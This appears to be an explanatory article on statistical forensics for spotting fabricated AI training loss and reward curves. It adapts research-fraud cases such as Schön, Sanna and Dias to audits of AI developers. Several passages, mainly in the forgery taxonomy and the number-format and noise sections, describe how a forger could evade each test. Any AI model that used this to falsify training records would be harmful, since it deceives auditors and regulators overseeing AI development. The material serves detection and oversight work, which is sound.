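# Statistical forensics for detecting fabricated loss and reward curves

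## Training curves as evidence, and the ways to falsify them

A training curve records how a measured quantity changed while a developer trained an AI model. The most common kind, the loss curve, tracks the model's prediction error. A reward curve tracks the average score a model earns when developers train it by trial and error. Engineers use these curves to see whether a run is going well, but a company may also show them to a regulator, a customer or the public as evidence for its account of how it built a model. Statistical forensics here means trying to tell from the numbers alone whether a curve came from the run it supposedly describes.

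### What happens in a training step, and what the log keeps

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training improves those probabilities through a short loop, which the tutorial *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) describes in a few lines. The program runs a batch of examples through the model, computes one number for how wrong the predictions were (the loss), works out for each parameter which way to move it to shrink the loss, moves them all a little, and starts again with a new batch. If θ stands for the parameters and g for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter, the simplest version of the update is

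θ_new = θ_old − η·g

where η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. Developers usually vary η over the run according to a schedule.

At each step, the software typically logs the step number, the loss on that batch, the learning rate and the gradient norm. The norm is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how strongly the batch's loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The software also periodically logs a validation loss, the error on text that the developer held back from training. The two losses can behave differently. In a small GPT built in a Manning textbook, the training loss keeps falling after the second pass through the data while the validation loss stalls, because the model has begun to memorise the training text.

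A training log contains far less data than the run that produced it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a GPT-2-type model for 18,000 steps on batches of 491,520 tokens. A loss curve recording every step of that run contains 18,000 numbers, while a single checkpoint of the model contains 124 million.

One of those 18,000 numbers, the loss at the start of training, can be predicted before the run. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *MicroGPT Visualized* works through this formula for a toy model with 27 possible tokens. An untrained model's random weights don't systematically favor any token, so each of the V tokens in its vocabulary gets a probability of roughly 1/V, and the loss is about −ln(1/V), or ln V. That is 3.3 for 27 tokens and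 about 10.8 for the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 (15.6 if the developer logs in bits). The loss then drops steeply while the model learns which tokens are common, falls more and more slowly after that, and ends at a few units or less. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

In reinforcement learning, no formula like ln V predicts where a curve should start. The model makes whole attempts at a task, called rollouts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. In their best set-up, a judge rewarded the model by comparing pairs of investigations, and a separate score for realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0 over three passes through the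 training material. An outsider could not have calculated the starting score of 4.6 in advance, because it depends on the task, the scorer and how good the model already was.

### Why an auditor would look at curves

Suppose a developer claims that a system is only a narrow tool, such as a patent translator trained on pairs of texts, and that nobody used reinforcement learning to train it as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Examining the finished model may not settle the matter, because a model can hide its capabilities. The training history is direct evidence. If the claim is true, the logs should contain loss curves but no reward curves, and they should account for all the time the developer's chips were busy.

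That last condition matters because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore hand over a genuine pretraining curve without disclosing the rest of the training, and no test of the curve would reveal the omission, because nothing in it is fabricated. But once the auditor insists on an account of the missing weeks, the developer could fabricate a loss curve to cover them.

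How a forger alters a loss curve depends on the claim it is meant to support. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Under such a scheme, a developer close to the limit would benefit from reporting a loss higher than the true one. A contractor who skipped half of the training a client paid for would instead want to report a lower loss.

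The South Korean startup Upstage has used loss curves to defend its claim to have trained a model from scratch. At the start of January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, which Upstage had built for a government programme, derived from a Chinese model. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in one small set of weights. The programme called for models trained from scratch, which the ministry in charge judged by evidence such as random starting weights and a traceable training history, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage's chief executive presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves that began high and fell gradually at a public session. Ko apologised soon afterwards, Digital Today reported. Later that month, a panel of ten outside specialists reviewed the competing teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud,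 NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

Digital Today noted that Solar Open has a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, so with random weights its loss should begin near ln 196,000, or about 12.2. A lightly retrained copy of a finished model, vocabulary included, would begin at a few units. Solar Open's high starting loss is therefore evidence against the simplest form of copying. It is much weaker evidence against keeping the body of a borrowed model and attaching a fresh vocabulary, because the new output layer would also guess at random at first, though the loss would probably then fall suspiciously fast. The starting value in a log is also easy to forge. Ko's complaint concerned the weights, not forged logs, and the checkpoints were stronger evidence anyway because an outsider can load and test them.

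Auditors will not always get checkpoints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training details and logs separately from access to model weights, and notes that developers still largely decide what third parties see. Auditors also cannot simply repeat the training. Choi and colleagues reckoned that a government doing so routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Re-executing selected stretches takes far less computing, but it requires checkpoints, the training data and suitable hardware. A test that works on the curve alone is attractive because it needs none of these.

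In 2023 Choi and colleagues described how a "Prover" who trained a model might convince a "Verifier" of what data went into it. One of the checks for spoofed records that they adopted from earlier work was to search for outliers in the trajectory of validation loss. Their verifier could recompute the validation loss from the checkpoints, which an auditor with only a log cannot do, but the check was still easy to evade. In one of their simulations, an attacker trained a model up to the fifth checkpoint, jumped to a different final model, and disguised the jump with artificial checkpoints blended from the two. By choosing the blends carefully, the attacker could mask any irregularity in the validation loss, though a test of what the checkpoints had memorised caught the fraud. Choi and colleagues add that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is unknown in advance,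 and this is the stage the patent translator's auditor is worried about.

### Four kinds of falsification

A curve is fabricated if some or all of its data did not come from the run it is said to describe. Developers can fabricate a curve in four ways, which differ in how much real training they involve.

The crudest way to falsify a training curve is to invent it from nothing. The forger picks a starting loss near ln V, a final loss that suits the claim and a smooth decline between them, then adds random noise. The forger has to know about every feature that real training would have left in the numbers and put each one in by hand.

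Editing changes some of the values in a real log. The developer might smooth away a jump in the loss where the training data changed, or slightly lower the last thousand values. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies companies that fine-tune a model on a client's behalf, and includes the case of a provider who misreports the loss at a step. It warns that a plausible loss curve does not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographically sealing the log stops the provider from changing values later, but does not correct values that were already false when the log was sealed.

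A developer may also fill in a missing stretch of a real curve, where the run stopped early or the chips were being used for something else. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, built forgeries of this type on small networks. Their forger trained honestly for 90%, 70% or 50% of the steps, then filled in the rest by repeating the statistics from the last genuine pass through the data, including loss and gradient norm, with added noise a tenth the size of the normal variation from step to step. A gap in the middle of a run is harder to fill than one at the end, because the filler has to join up with genuine data on both sides.

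The last method is to transplant a curve, submitting the complete, unaltered log of a different run. The developer of the patent translator might present last year's log from an honest translation model as the history of this one. Because the whole curve came from real training, a test of whether the numbers look natural won't detect the substitution, and Nguyen and colleagues say that statistics copied from a separate honest run pass their statistical check. An auditor can still look for mismatches between the curve and the developer's other declarations. For example, if the developer presents the log of a model with a 50,257-token vocabulary as that of a model with a 196,000-token vocabulary, the curve will start about 1.4 units too low. A forger who knows this will choose a run that matches the declarations, or pay for one.

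### A choice between two hypotheses

An auditor must decide whether a training curve came from the run as described or whether some or all of it came from elsewhere. The auditor cannot check the curve against a correct answer, because two honest runs from different random starting weights end up with different models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask whether the record looks like something a genuine run of the stated procedure would produce. A test reduces the curve to a suspicion score, and the auditor flags every curve that scores above some threshold.

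The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that the test wrongly flags. If four honest runs score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and three forged runs score 3, 5 and 7, a threshold of 4.5 catches two of the three forgeries but also flags one of the four honest runs, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 clears all the honest runs but misses two forgeries. Lowering it to 2.5 catches every forgery but flags half of the honest runs.

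Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers often use a measure that doesn't need one. The AUC ("area under the curve", though not a training curve) is the chance that a random forged run scores as more suspicious than a random honest one. The example has three forged runs and four honest ones, which make 12 pairs. The forgery that scored 3 ranks above two honest runs, the one that scored 5 ranks above three, and the one that scored 7 ranks above all four. The forgery therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has an AUC of 0.5. None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried on the filled-in runs just described had an AUC above 0.56.

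An auditor can estimate a false-positive rate from honest runs alone, provided that they resemble the run in question. Estimating an AUC also requires forgeries, so the result holds only for the forger who made them. Choi and colleagues give a stricter formal definition, under which the verifier must accept honest records with high probability and reject the spoofs of *every* adversary with feasible computing power. They say they have not proved that their own methods meet this definition.

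False positives also add up across tests. If an auditor applies seven independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, about 30% of honest runs will fail at least one. If forgeries are rare, even a single test can flag mostly honest runs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are forged, and the test catches 8 of them while flagging 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of the roughly 58 flagged runs would then be honest.

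## Digit, variance and smoothness tests from research-fraud cases

Most statistical tests for invented data come from science, where an investigator often has only the published numbers. An auditor who has only a loss curve is in a similar position. According to *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), when there is no outside record to check the data against, investigators can only ask whether the numbers agree with one another and whether they are plausible. Some of the tests they built on these two criteria also work on training logs, but others would flag every honest run.

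### Leading digits and last digits

Benford's law concerns the first digit of a number. In many collections of figures, such as the populations of towns, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The law gives the share that begin with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1% for 1, 12.5% for 3 and 4.6% for 9. Investigators have used it to look for financial and electoral fraud, on the theory that people who make up figures get these proportions wrong.

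Benford's law works for numbers that spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to 10 takes up only 4.6%. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, says the law needs a range of roughly 1 to 1,000,000 and that any cut-off at either end undermines it.

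A loss curve covers too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply. Suppose a GPT-2-type model starts at a loss of 10.8 and finishes 18,000 steps later at 3.2, which is a range of about half a power of ten. If the loss falls below 4 after 1,500 steps, then 92% of the logged values begin with a 3, against the 12.5% that Benford's law predicts. The test can't distinguish a genuine log from a competent forgery, because both fail it by a huge margin.

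The changes in loss from one step to the next look more promising, because they range from tiny to fairly large. But their leading digits depend on how noisy the run is. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 36% of them begin with a 1. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the share is about 22%. Neither figure is suspicious, and a forger who adds normal noise of the same size gets the same distribution of leading digits.

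Last-digit tests assume that if an instrument measures precisely enough, the final digit is close to random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers may favour some digits over others. The statisticians Mosimann and Ratnaparkhi developed the test during the case of Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist whom a federal appeals panel cleared in 1996. The precision the test needs depends on the data. When Hartgerink drew 100,000 values from a standard normal distribution, the first and second digits were clearly uneven, but the third was nearly uniform.

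Testing for human digit preferences doesn't help when software wrote the numbers, because the sixth decimal place of a value from a random-number generator is as close to uniform as that of a real loss. The test could still catch someone who typed the values by hand or estimated them from a plot, but hardly anyone would forge 18,000 values that way. It can also wrongly flag honest logs, because some number formats allow only a few final digits.

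### Checking the number format

A computer stores a number with a fixed count of binary digits, so it can represent only certain values. A 32-bit floating-point number (a "float") has 24 significant binary digits. Between 2 and 4, the first digit stands for 2 and the last for 2⁻²², so every value in that range is a multiple of 2⁻²², or about 0.00000024. The bfloat16 format, which developers use to save memory and time, has only 8 significant digits, so its values between 2 and 4 are multiples of 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625.

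An auditor can check whether the logged values are possible in the number format the developer declared. Suppose a developer says the software logged the loss in bfloat16, and the log contains the values 2.734375 and 2.7412. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64. The first value is possible because multiplying it by 64 gives 175, a whole number. Multiplying the second by 64 gives 175.4368, so the software cannot have logged it as the developer claims.

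From 2 up to 4, there are only 128 bfloat16 values but 2,000,000 numbers with six decimal places. A forger who generates losses in that range in ordinary precision and rounds them to six places will match a bfloat16 value about once in 15,625 entries, so the forgery would almost certainly fail within the first few. The spacing between bfloat16 values doubles at each power of two, from 1/64 between 2 and 4 to 1/32 between 4 and 8 and 1/16 between 8 and 16. A GPT-2-type model with random weights should start with a loss near 10.825, which a bfloat16 log would record as 10.8125.

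The test works better when the log has more decimals. With four decimals, a random value matches the bfloat16 grid only about once in 156 attempts, but with two, 64% of possible values match and the test is nearly worthless. Four decimals are too few for 32-bit floats, because their grid is so fine that every four-decimal number lies close to a permitted value.

Genuine losses can also fall between grid points. If two chips report losses of 2.734375 and 2.75 and the software averages them in higher precision, the log will show 2.7421875, which is not a whole number of sixty-fourths (175.5). Training software may also calculate the loss in 32 bits even when the rest of the model runs in bfloat16. A log that fails the test is therefore inconsistent with the developer's description of the logging, but the developer may have described it carelessly.

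A forger who knows the format can pass this test with one extra line of code that multiplies each invented value by 64, rounds it and divides by 64. The test is more useful for detecting edits. If 17,000 values are multiples of 1/64 and 1,000 in the middle are not, the auditor can ask about those 1,000 steps, since someone may have altered the values or an engineer may have changed the logging code.

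The last-digit test, which expects uniform final digits, fails on the same grid. Every bfloat16 value between 2 and 4, except 3, ends in 5 when written out in full, so a genuine log in this format would look far from random.

### Noise that is too regular

Some fabricated data can be detected because they vary too little. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) described two cases of suspected fraud in psychology that he found using only published averages and standard deviations. In the first, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported that people behave more kindly in physically high places. In one experiment, participants stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ordinary level, and poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The average amounts differed widely (39.74, 85.74 and 65.73 grams, respectively), but the standard deviations were almost the same (25.09, 24.58 and 25.65).

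A standard deviation calculated from a small sample is itself uncertain. For n observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its typical error is about

σ / √(2n)

Each group had 15 people, so the reported standard deviations should have varied by about 25.11/√30, or 4.58, but they varied by only 0.54. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming the true standard deviation was the same in all three groups, and found standard deviations at least this similar in only 1.3% of the simulations. This assumption favours the accused, because any real difference between the groups would have pushed the standard deviations further apart.

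A 1.3% probability is weak evidence for such a serious charge, especially since Simonsohn ran the test because the numbers already looked odd. He therefore combined all three experiments in the paper, which reduced the probability to 15 in 100,000. He also found that standard deviations varied much more in other researchers' work using similar methods, while two earlier papers by Sanna had the same unusually similar standard deviations. In the raw data from the hot sauce experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest values was 76, 76 and 74 in the three groups, although extremes normally vary a lot between samples.

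In the second case, involving the psychologist Dirk Smeesters, the group averages themselves were too similar. Smeesters suggested to investigators that coding mistakes or the removal of inattentive participants might explain this. Simonsohn replied that coding mistakes add noise, and that removing noisy answers makes averages differ more relative to the remaining variation. In both cases, a committee at the researcher's institution investigated, and the researcher resigned.

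An auditor could apply the same idea to a loss curve by removing the smooth trend and splitting the residual noise into windows of 100 steps. If the noise values are independent and normal, the standard deviation should vary from window to window by about 1/√200, or 7%. If all the windows agree to within 1%, the noise is too regular. Here too, assuming a constant true noise level favours the developer, because changes in the noise during a real run would make the windows differ more.

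But this test only catches people who invent variation by eye. A forger who draws 18,000 values from a random-number generator gets the 7% variation automatically. To catch that forger, the auditor must know enough about training, as well as sampling, to check whether the noise is the right size for the declared batches and changes over the run as real noise does.

Simonsohn's precautions apply to loss and reward curves better than his formula does. He advised investigators to check several papers by the same author before suspecting fraud, compare them with similar work by others, examine the raw data, and give the author time to respond in private. An auditor can look at a developer's other runs, and at comparable runs by other developers, before treating one strange curve as evidence of fraud.

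### Noise that appears twice

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, became famous around 2000 for his results with transistors made from organic materials. In 2002, colleagues noticed that two of his papers showed very similar curves for two different materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that the noise at both ends matched "down to each supposedly random wiggle". Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same noise at one end of a third curve, for another material. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and published a correction.

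Schön had deleted nearly all of his raw files, reportedly because his computer lacked space, so the committee Bell Labs appointed faced a problem familiar from Simonsohn's requests for data. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) relied instead on processed data embedded in electronic drafts of the papers. One figure supposedly showed the electrical resistance of a plastic at four charge densities, but one of its curves was another curve multiplied by 3.96 at every point except one.

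Other data were too precise or too smooth. The committee calculated that the precision in one unpublished paper would have required 5,000 measurements, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). Schön also admitted replacing part of a measured curve with a mathematical function, because "a smoother curve would look much better". The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Labs fired him.

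Repeated noise is strong evidence because it rarely occurs by chance. Two genuine runs of the same model can have almost the same trend, but their independent noise should not match. An auditor can check this by subtracting the trend from each curve and correlating what is left. For 1,000 steps of unrelated noise, the correlation will typically be about 0.03 in either direction, and the largest in a billion such comparisons would be only about 0.2. Multiplying a curve by 3.96 or lowering all of it by 0.1 doesn't change the correlation.

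Unlike Schön's transistors, two training runs can share noise for an innocent reason. If they read the same batches in the same order, a batch of difficult text can raise the loss in both. The auditor therefore needs to know the order of the data before drawing conclusions from a moderate correlation. If two long logs agree to the last digit, however, they almost certainly record the same run, or an exact repeat of it with the same starting weights, data and arithmetic.

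This search is one of the few tests that can expose a transplanted curve, but only if the auditor also has the log the curve came from. It would catch a developer who submits the same log for two models, but not one who transplants a log that no outsider has seen.

The search can also find copying within a single curve, such as the repeated statistics that Nguyen and colleagues' forger used as filler. If the filler follows the last genuine pass step by step, with a tenth of the normal noise added, its noise will correlate at about 0.995 with the original noise. The forger can avoid this by keeping only the smooth trend and adding new noise, which takes little more work than copying.

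### A smooth curve beneath the data

The most elaborate of these investigations concerned a claim of superconductivity at room temperature. In October 2020 Snider and colleagues, a team led by the physicists Ranga Dias and Ashkan Salamat, reported in Nature that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen conducted electricity without resistance at about 15 °C under enormous pressure. Part of the evidence was magnetic. A coil next to the sample produced a voltage, which should drop when the sample becomes superconducting. Because the drop is tiny compared with the background voltage, the team published a corrected signal:

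published signal = measured voltage − background

The paper stated that the background came from a separate measurement at a pressure where the sample was not superconducting. Dias and Salamat (2021), in *Standard Superconductivity in Carbonaceous Sulfur Hydride*, later released tables of the measured voltages and the published signal. Van der Marel and Hirsch (2022) used these tables to analyze the signal in *Extended Comment on Nature 586, 373 (2020) by E. Snider et al*, most extensively for the data at 160 gigapascals.

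They began by subtracting each value from the next. Ordinary measurement noise would have scattered these differences, but the differences formed several parallel curves, separated by whole multiples of about 0.1655 nanovolts (billionths of a volt). The signal apparently contained sudden jumps, each a multiple of that step.

Next, they removed the jumps by shifting each stretch of data up or down by the right number of steps. They refined the step size to 0.16555 nanovolts by choosing the value that left the least noise. The resulting curve was very smooth. The steep rise at 170 kelvin, which was supposed to mark the superconducting transition, had disappeared along with the jumps.

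They then examined the smooth curve's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes. This derivative consisted of 14 straight segments joined end to end, which means the curve itself was a chain of 14 cubic polynomials. Plotting software produces exactly this when it draws a cubic spline, a smooth line through a set of chosen points, in this case 15. The second derivative also fell to zero at both ends, which is the standard setting in commercial plotting software. The published signal was thus the sum of a staircase and a spline, with almost no random noise.

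Van der Marel and Hirsch considered an innocent explanation, but it did not fit the data that Dias and Salamat had released. A digital instrument on a coarse setting records voltages in fixed steps, and a researcher might subtract a fitted smooth curve instead of a noisy background. The staircase would then be the real measurement, and the spline would be the background with its sign reversed. But the released measured voltages contained steps as small as 0.0001 nanovolts, more than a thousand times finer than the staircase's, and the background implied by the tables was noisy and had a different shape from the spline.

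The published signal was also much less noisy than the voltage it supposedly came from. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another, independent one should give a result noisier than either. Van der Marel and Hirsch compared the signal, the measured voltage and the background by taking differences four times, which removes any cubic curve and leaves the jumps and noise. The measured voltage shared noise with the background, but the published signal did not. Their simulations reproduced this pattern when they started with the signal and added a noisy background to create the "measured" voltage. They concluded that the supposedly measured voltage was not raw data. The signals at the other five pressures also contained regular steps, although at the highest pressure the link to the measured voltage was less clear.

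Dias and Salamat gave more than one account of the background in their superconductivity paper. In 2021, they wrote that they had taken the profile from a measurement at a non-superconducting pressure and scaled it to match the signal. They also objected that critics had extracted numbers from an image of a graph, whose pixels would naturally create regular steps. That objection doesn't apply to the later analysis, which used the released tables. In a 2022 reply, they said they had not used the measured voltages from the non-superconducting sample as the background, but had constructed a "user defined background" from the data on either side of each transition.

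Nature retracted the paper on 26 September 2022, Quanta Magazine reported. Chemistry World quoted the retraction notice as saying that the background subtraction used "a non-standard, user-defined procedure" that the paper had not specified, and that this undermined confidence in the magnetic data. Dias said that all of the authors disagreed with the retraction and that the notice did not question the superconductivity itself. Hirsch complained that the notice still treated the raw data as real measurements. In 2024, The Hindu reported that a University of Rochester investigation into 16 allegations against Dias had found fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. *Superconductivity researcher who committed misconduct exits university* (Garisto, 2024) reported that the university no longer employs him.

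Taking repeated differences of a loss curve is just as easy. If a forger draws a spline through a dozen plausible losses and adds nothing else, the second differences will reveal the straight segments, but random noise hides them. In one of van der Marel and Hirsch's simulations, noise of up to 0.03 nanovolts completely hid steps of the same size. Training losses are known to be noisy, so a forger is unlikely to leave the noise out of a raw log.

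A smoothed log is a likelier place to find a bare spline, because developers often present running averages and a reader won't expect much noise. Smoothing does not necessarily remove the evidence, though. One common method calculates each smoothed value s from the previous one and the latest raw loss x:

sₜ = β·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·xₜ

An auditor who knows β can reverse the smoothing. With β = 0.99, the raw loss is 100 times the current smoothed value minus 99 times the previous one. If the log keeps four decimals, rounding adds an error of at most 0.01, so noise of several hundredths would still be visible. If the recovered losses also form a perfectly smooth line, the developer needs to explain why.

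Auditors can also compare raw and processed data for loss and reward curves. Suppose a forger draws the smooth curve first and adds noise to create a raw log, much as van der Marel and Hirsch believe happened with the voltages. If the forger submits both, the auditor can smooth the raw log by the declared method. The result will contain small wobbles from the added noise that the submitted smooth curve lacks. A forger can avoid this mismatch by calculating the smooth curve from the forged log.

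### Testing the tests on known forgeries

Famous fraud cases are a poor guide to a test's reliability because investigators remember the test that worked. The cases don't show how many forgeries the same test would miss, or how many honest researchers it would wrongly flag. To find out, Hartgerink and three colleagues asked researchers to fabricate data, in work that first appeared as *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019).

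The team used the Stroop task, in which participants name the colour of a word's lettering and take longer when the word spells a different colour. They collected 21 genuine datasets from a large collaborative project and 28 forgeries from psychology researchers. Each dataset had 25 participants and listed each participant's average response time and standard deviation for matching and mismatched colours, 100 numbers in all. The forgers earned €100 each, and the three whose data were hardest to detect earned another €100. The forgers did not know which tests the team would use.

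| Test | AUC | Genuine datasets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benford's law, average times | 0.02 and 0.04 | 21 of 21 |
| Benford's law, standard deviations | 0.16 and 0.55 | 21 and 13 of 21 |
| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 | at most 2 of 21 |
| Similarity of standard deviations | 1.00 | 21 of 21 |
| Correlations between averages and standard deviations | 0.55 to 0.83 | not given |
| Combined test, without Benford's law | 0.96 | 21 of 21 |
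| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 | not given |

The right-hand column uses a 5% threshold for last digits and 1% for the others. The Benford's law test did worse than guessing on the average times, because it nearly always ranked the genuine data as more suspicious. Real response times mostly lie between a few hundred and two thousand milliseconds, a range almost as unsuitable for Benford's law as that of a training loss. Reversing the test's ranking would give an excellent AUC on these data, but probably only because the forgers' averages were too spread out. The last-digit test caught at most 2 of the 28 forgeries, so even people inventing small datasets largely avoided the mistake it is designed to detect.

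The test on standard deviations separated genuine from forged data perfectly, yet at the usual threshold it flagged every dataset of both kinds. This can happen because an AUC depends only on how the datasets rank against one another, while the threshold is valid only if the test's statistical model describes genuine data, which it did not here. The researchers could tell which datasets were unusual only because they had 21 genuine ones for comparison.

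The variance test's accuracy depends heavily on which results are assumed to share the same true spread. In another experiment, Hartgerink and colleagues compared 36 genuine and 39 forged sets of results from studies of how people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. When the team assumed the same true spread across very different questions, one version of the test had an AUC of 0.26 and another flagged all 36 genuine sets. Grouping comparable results raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.83. At a 1% threshold, both versions then caught 9 of the 39 forgeries with no false alarms.

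For a training log, this means comparing its residual noise with noise from honest runs that had similar models, batches and schedules. A generic 5% threshold could easily misclassify a normal run as fabricated if its noise changes as the learning rate falls. Because the comparison requires honest runs, a developer with many genuine logs has an advantage over an auditor with few.

Random-number generators gave the human forgers limited help. In the Stroop experiment, 19 of the 28 forgers used one, and the variance test still detected all 19, because they had to choose the spread of the random numbers themselves and chose unrealistic ones. In the experiment on estimates, however, forgers who used generators exaggerated their effects less, and the average AUC for detecting oversized effects fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Only 11 people were in that group, so the difference may not be reliable. Someone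 forging a training curve can avoid the Stroop forgers' mistake by measuring the spread in a real log.

Later work has not settled which methods are reliable. Crone (2025) compared retracted psychology articles with legitimate ones using four popular methods, and described earlier evidence on which methods work well as largely inconsistent. One of the four, GRIM, checks whether a reported average could come from the stated number of whole-number scores, so it is more relevant to average rewards than to losses.

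Of the tests in the Stroop experiment, the correlation tests may suit training logs best. Forgers did poorly at inventing averages and standard deviations that moved together as they do in real data, and tests of that relation had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.83. A training log also contains linked quantities, since an unusual batch can affect both the loss and the gradient norm at the same step. A forger who invents each column separately will lose that link. Copying entire rows from a genuine log preserves it, but the auditor can search for the duplicated noise.

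## Random variation in a real loss curve

Like the forgers in the Stroop experiment, someone who invents a loss curve has to choose how much noise to add. In a real run, the amount of noise depends mainly on the batch size and how much the examples in a batch differ, so an auditor who knows the batch size can estimate how much noise to expect.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the jitter from one step to the next comes from the examples in the batch. A batch with a lot of legal boilerplate will have a lower loss than one full of chemical names. If the developer shuffled the data well, this variation is independent from one step to the next, so a hard batch at step 5,000 doesn't make a hard batch at step 5,001 any more or less likely.

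The path the weights have taken causes slower variation in the loss. Several unusual batches in a row can leave the weights slightly worse, and the loss then stays slightly high for some time. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that fluctuations within a run are strongly correlated over time. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model could remove, then divided each curve by its final value. Much of the noise near the end cancelled because the same drift affected both the final loss and the losses just before it.

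The random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Two honest runs that differ only in their seeds will produce different curves.

Hardware arithmetic adds a little more random variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Using a different number of chips changes the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

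Numerical errors can pull a loss curve away from its expected path as well as add jitter. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the rescaled curves of smaller models. The gap between them revealed a numerical problem well before the larger model's loss began to rise.

### The noise in a batch average

Suppose a batch contains n sequences, which are stretches of text of a fixed length, and the loss on a single sequence has a standard deviation of s. If the sequences are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of the total loss is n·s². The software logs the total divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n, and the standard deviation of the logged loss is the square root of that:

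σ = s / √n

With 2,000 sequences per batch and s = 0.5, σ is 0.5/44.7, or about 0.011. A batch four times as large would have half the noise.

Counting tokens instead of sequences may seem more natural, but it gives only about a seventh of the earlier answer. If each sequence has about 2,000 tokens, the batch contains 4 million. The loss varies much more between single tokens than between whole sequences, so suppose its standard deviation across tokens is 3. The formula then gives 3/√4,000,000, or 0.0015.

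This figure is too small because tokens in the same document are related. If the first paragraph of a document is hard to predict, the rest probably is too, so its 2,000 tokens are not 2,000 independent samples. Even a weak relation makes a large difference. If any two tokens in a sequence of m tokens have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sequence's average loss exceeds that of independent tokens by a factor of

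1 + (m − 1)·ρ

When m is 2,000, a correlation of just 0.027 makes the variance 55 times larger. That is enough to raise 0.0015 to 0.011.

The value of 0.5 for s is an assumption, and measurements from an open project suggest it may be too high. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested a 50-million-parameter model on 204,800 sequences of about 4,096 tokens each. They used s/√n to estimate the standard error of the average loss and got 0.00063, so s must have been about 0.285.

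A batch of 2,000 sequences of that length would have noise of 0.0064. For sequences half as long, s would be between 0.285 and 0.40, depending on how similar in difficulty the two halves of a sequence are, and the noise would be between 0.006 and 0.009.

These values won't apply to every run. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the sampling error shrinks as models get larger or train on more text. They trained on web text filtered for quality, and the loss on a mixture of code, prose and many languages would probably vary more. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) saw a less stable training loss on one web dataset than on another, and suggested that document length might explain the difference.

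### Testing the size of the noise

To test a log, an auditor can take a stretch late in training, fit a smooth line to it and subtract the line. Suppose the developer declares 2,000 sequences per batch, so the auditor expects noise of 0.011, but the residual noise over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.005. For N independent, normally distributed values, the statistic

χ² = (N − 1) · (observed SD)² / (expected SD)²

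follows a chi-square distribution. With N = 1,000, its mean is 999 and its standard deviation is about 45. (Fitting the line lowers the mean very slightly.) About 95% of honest logs would score between 913 and 1,088, which corresponds to noise between 0.0105 and 0.0115. This log scores 206, almost 18 standard deviations below the mean.

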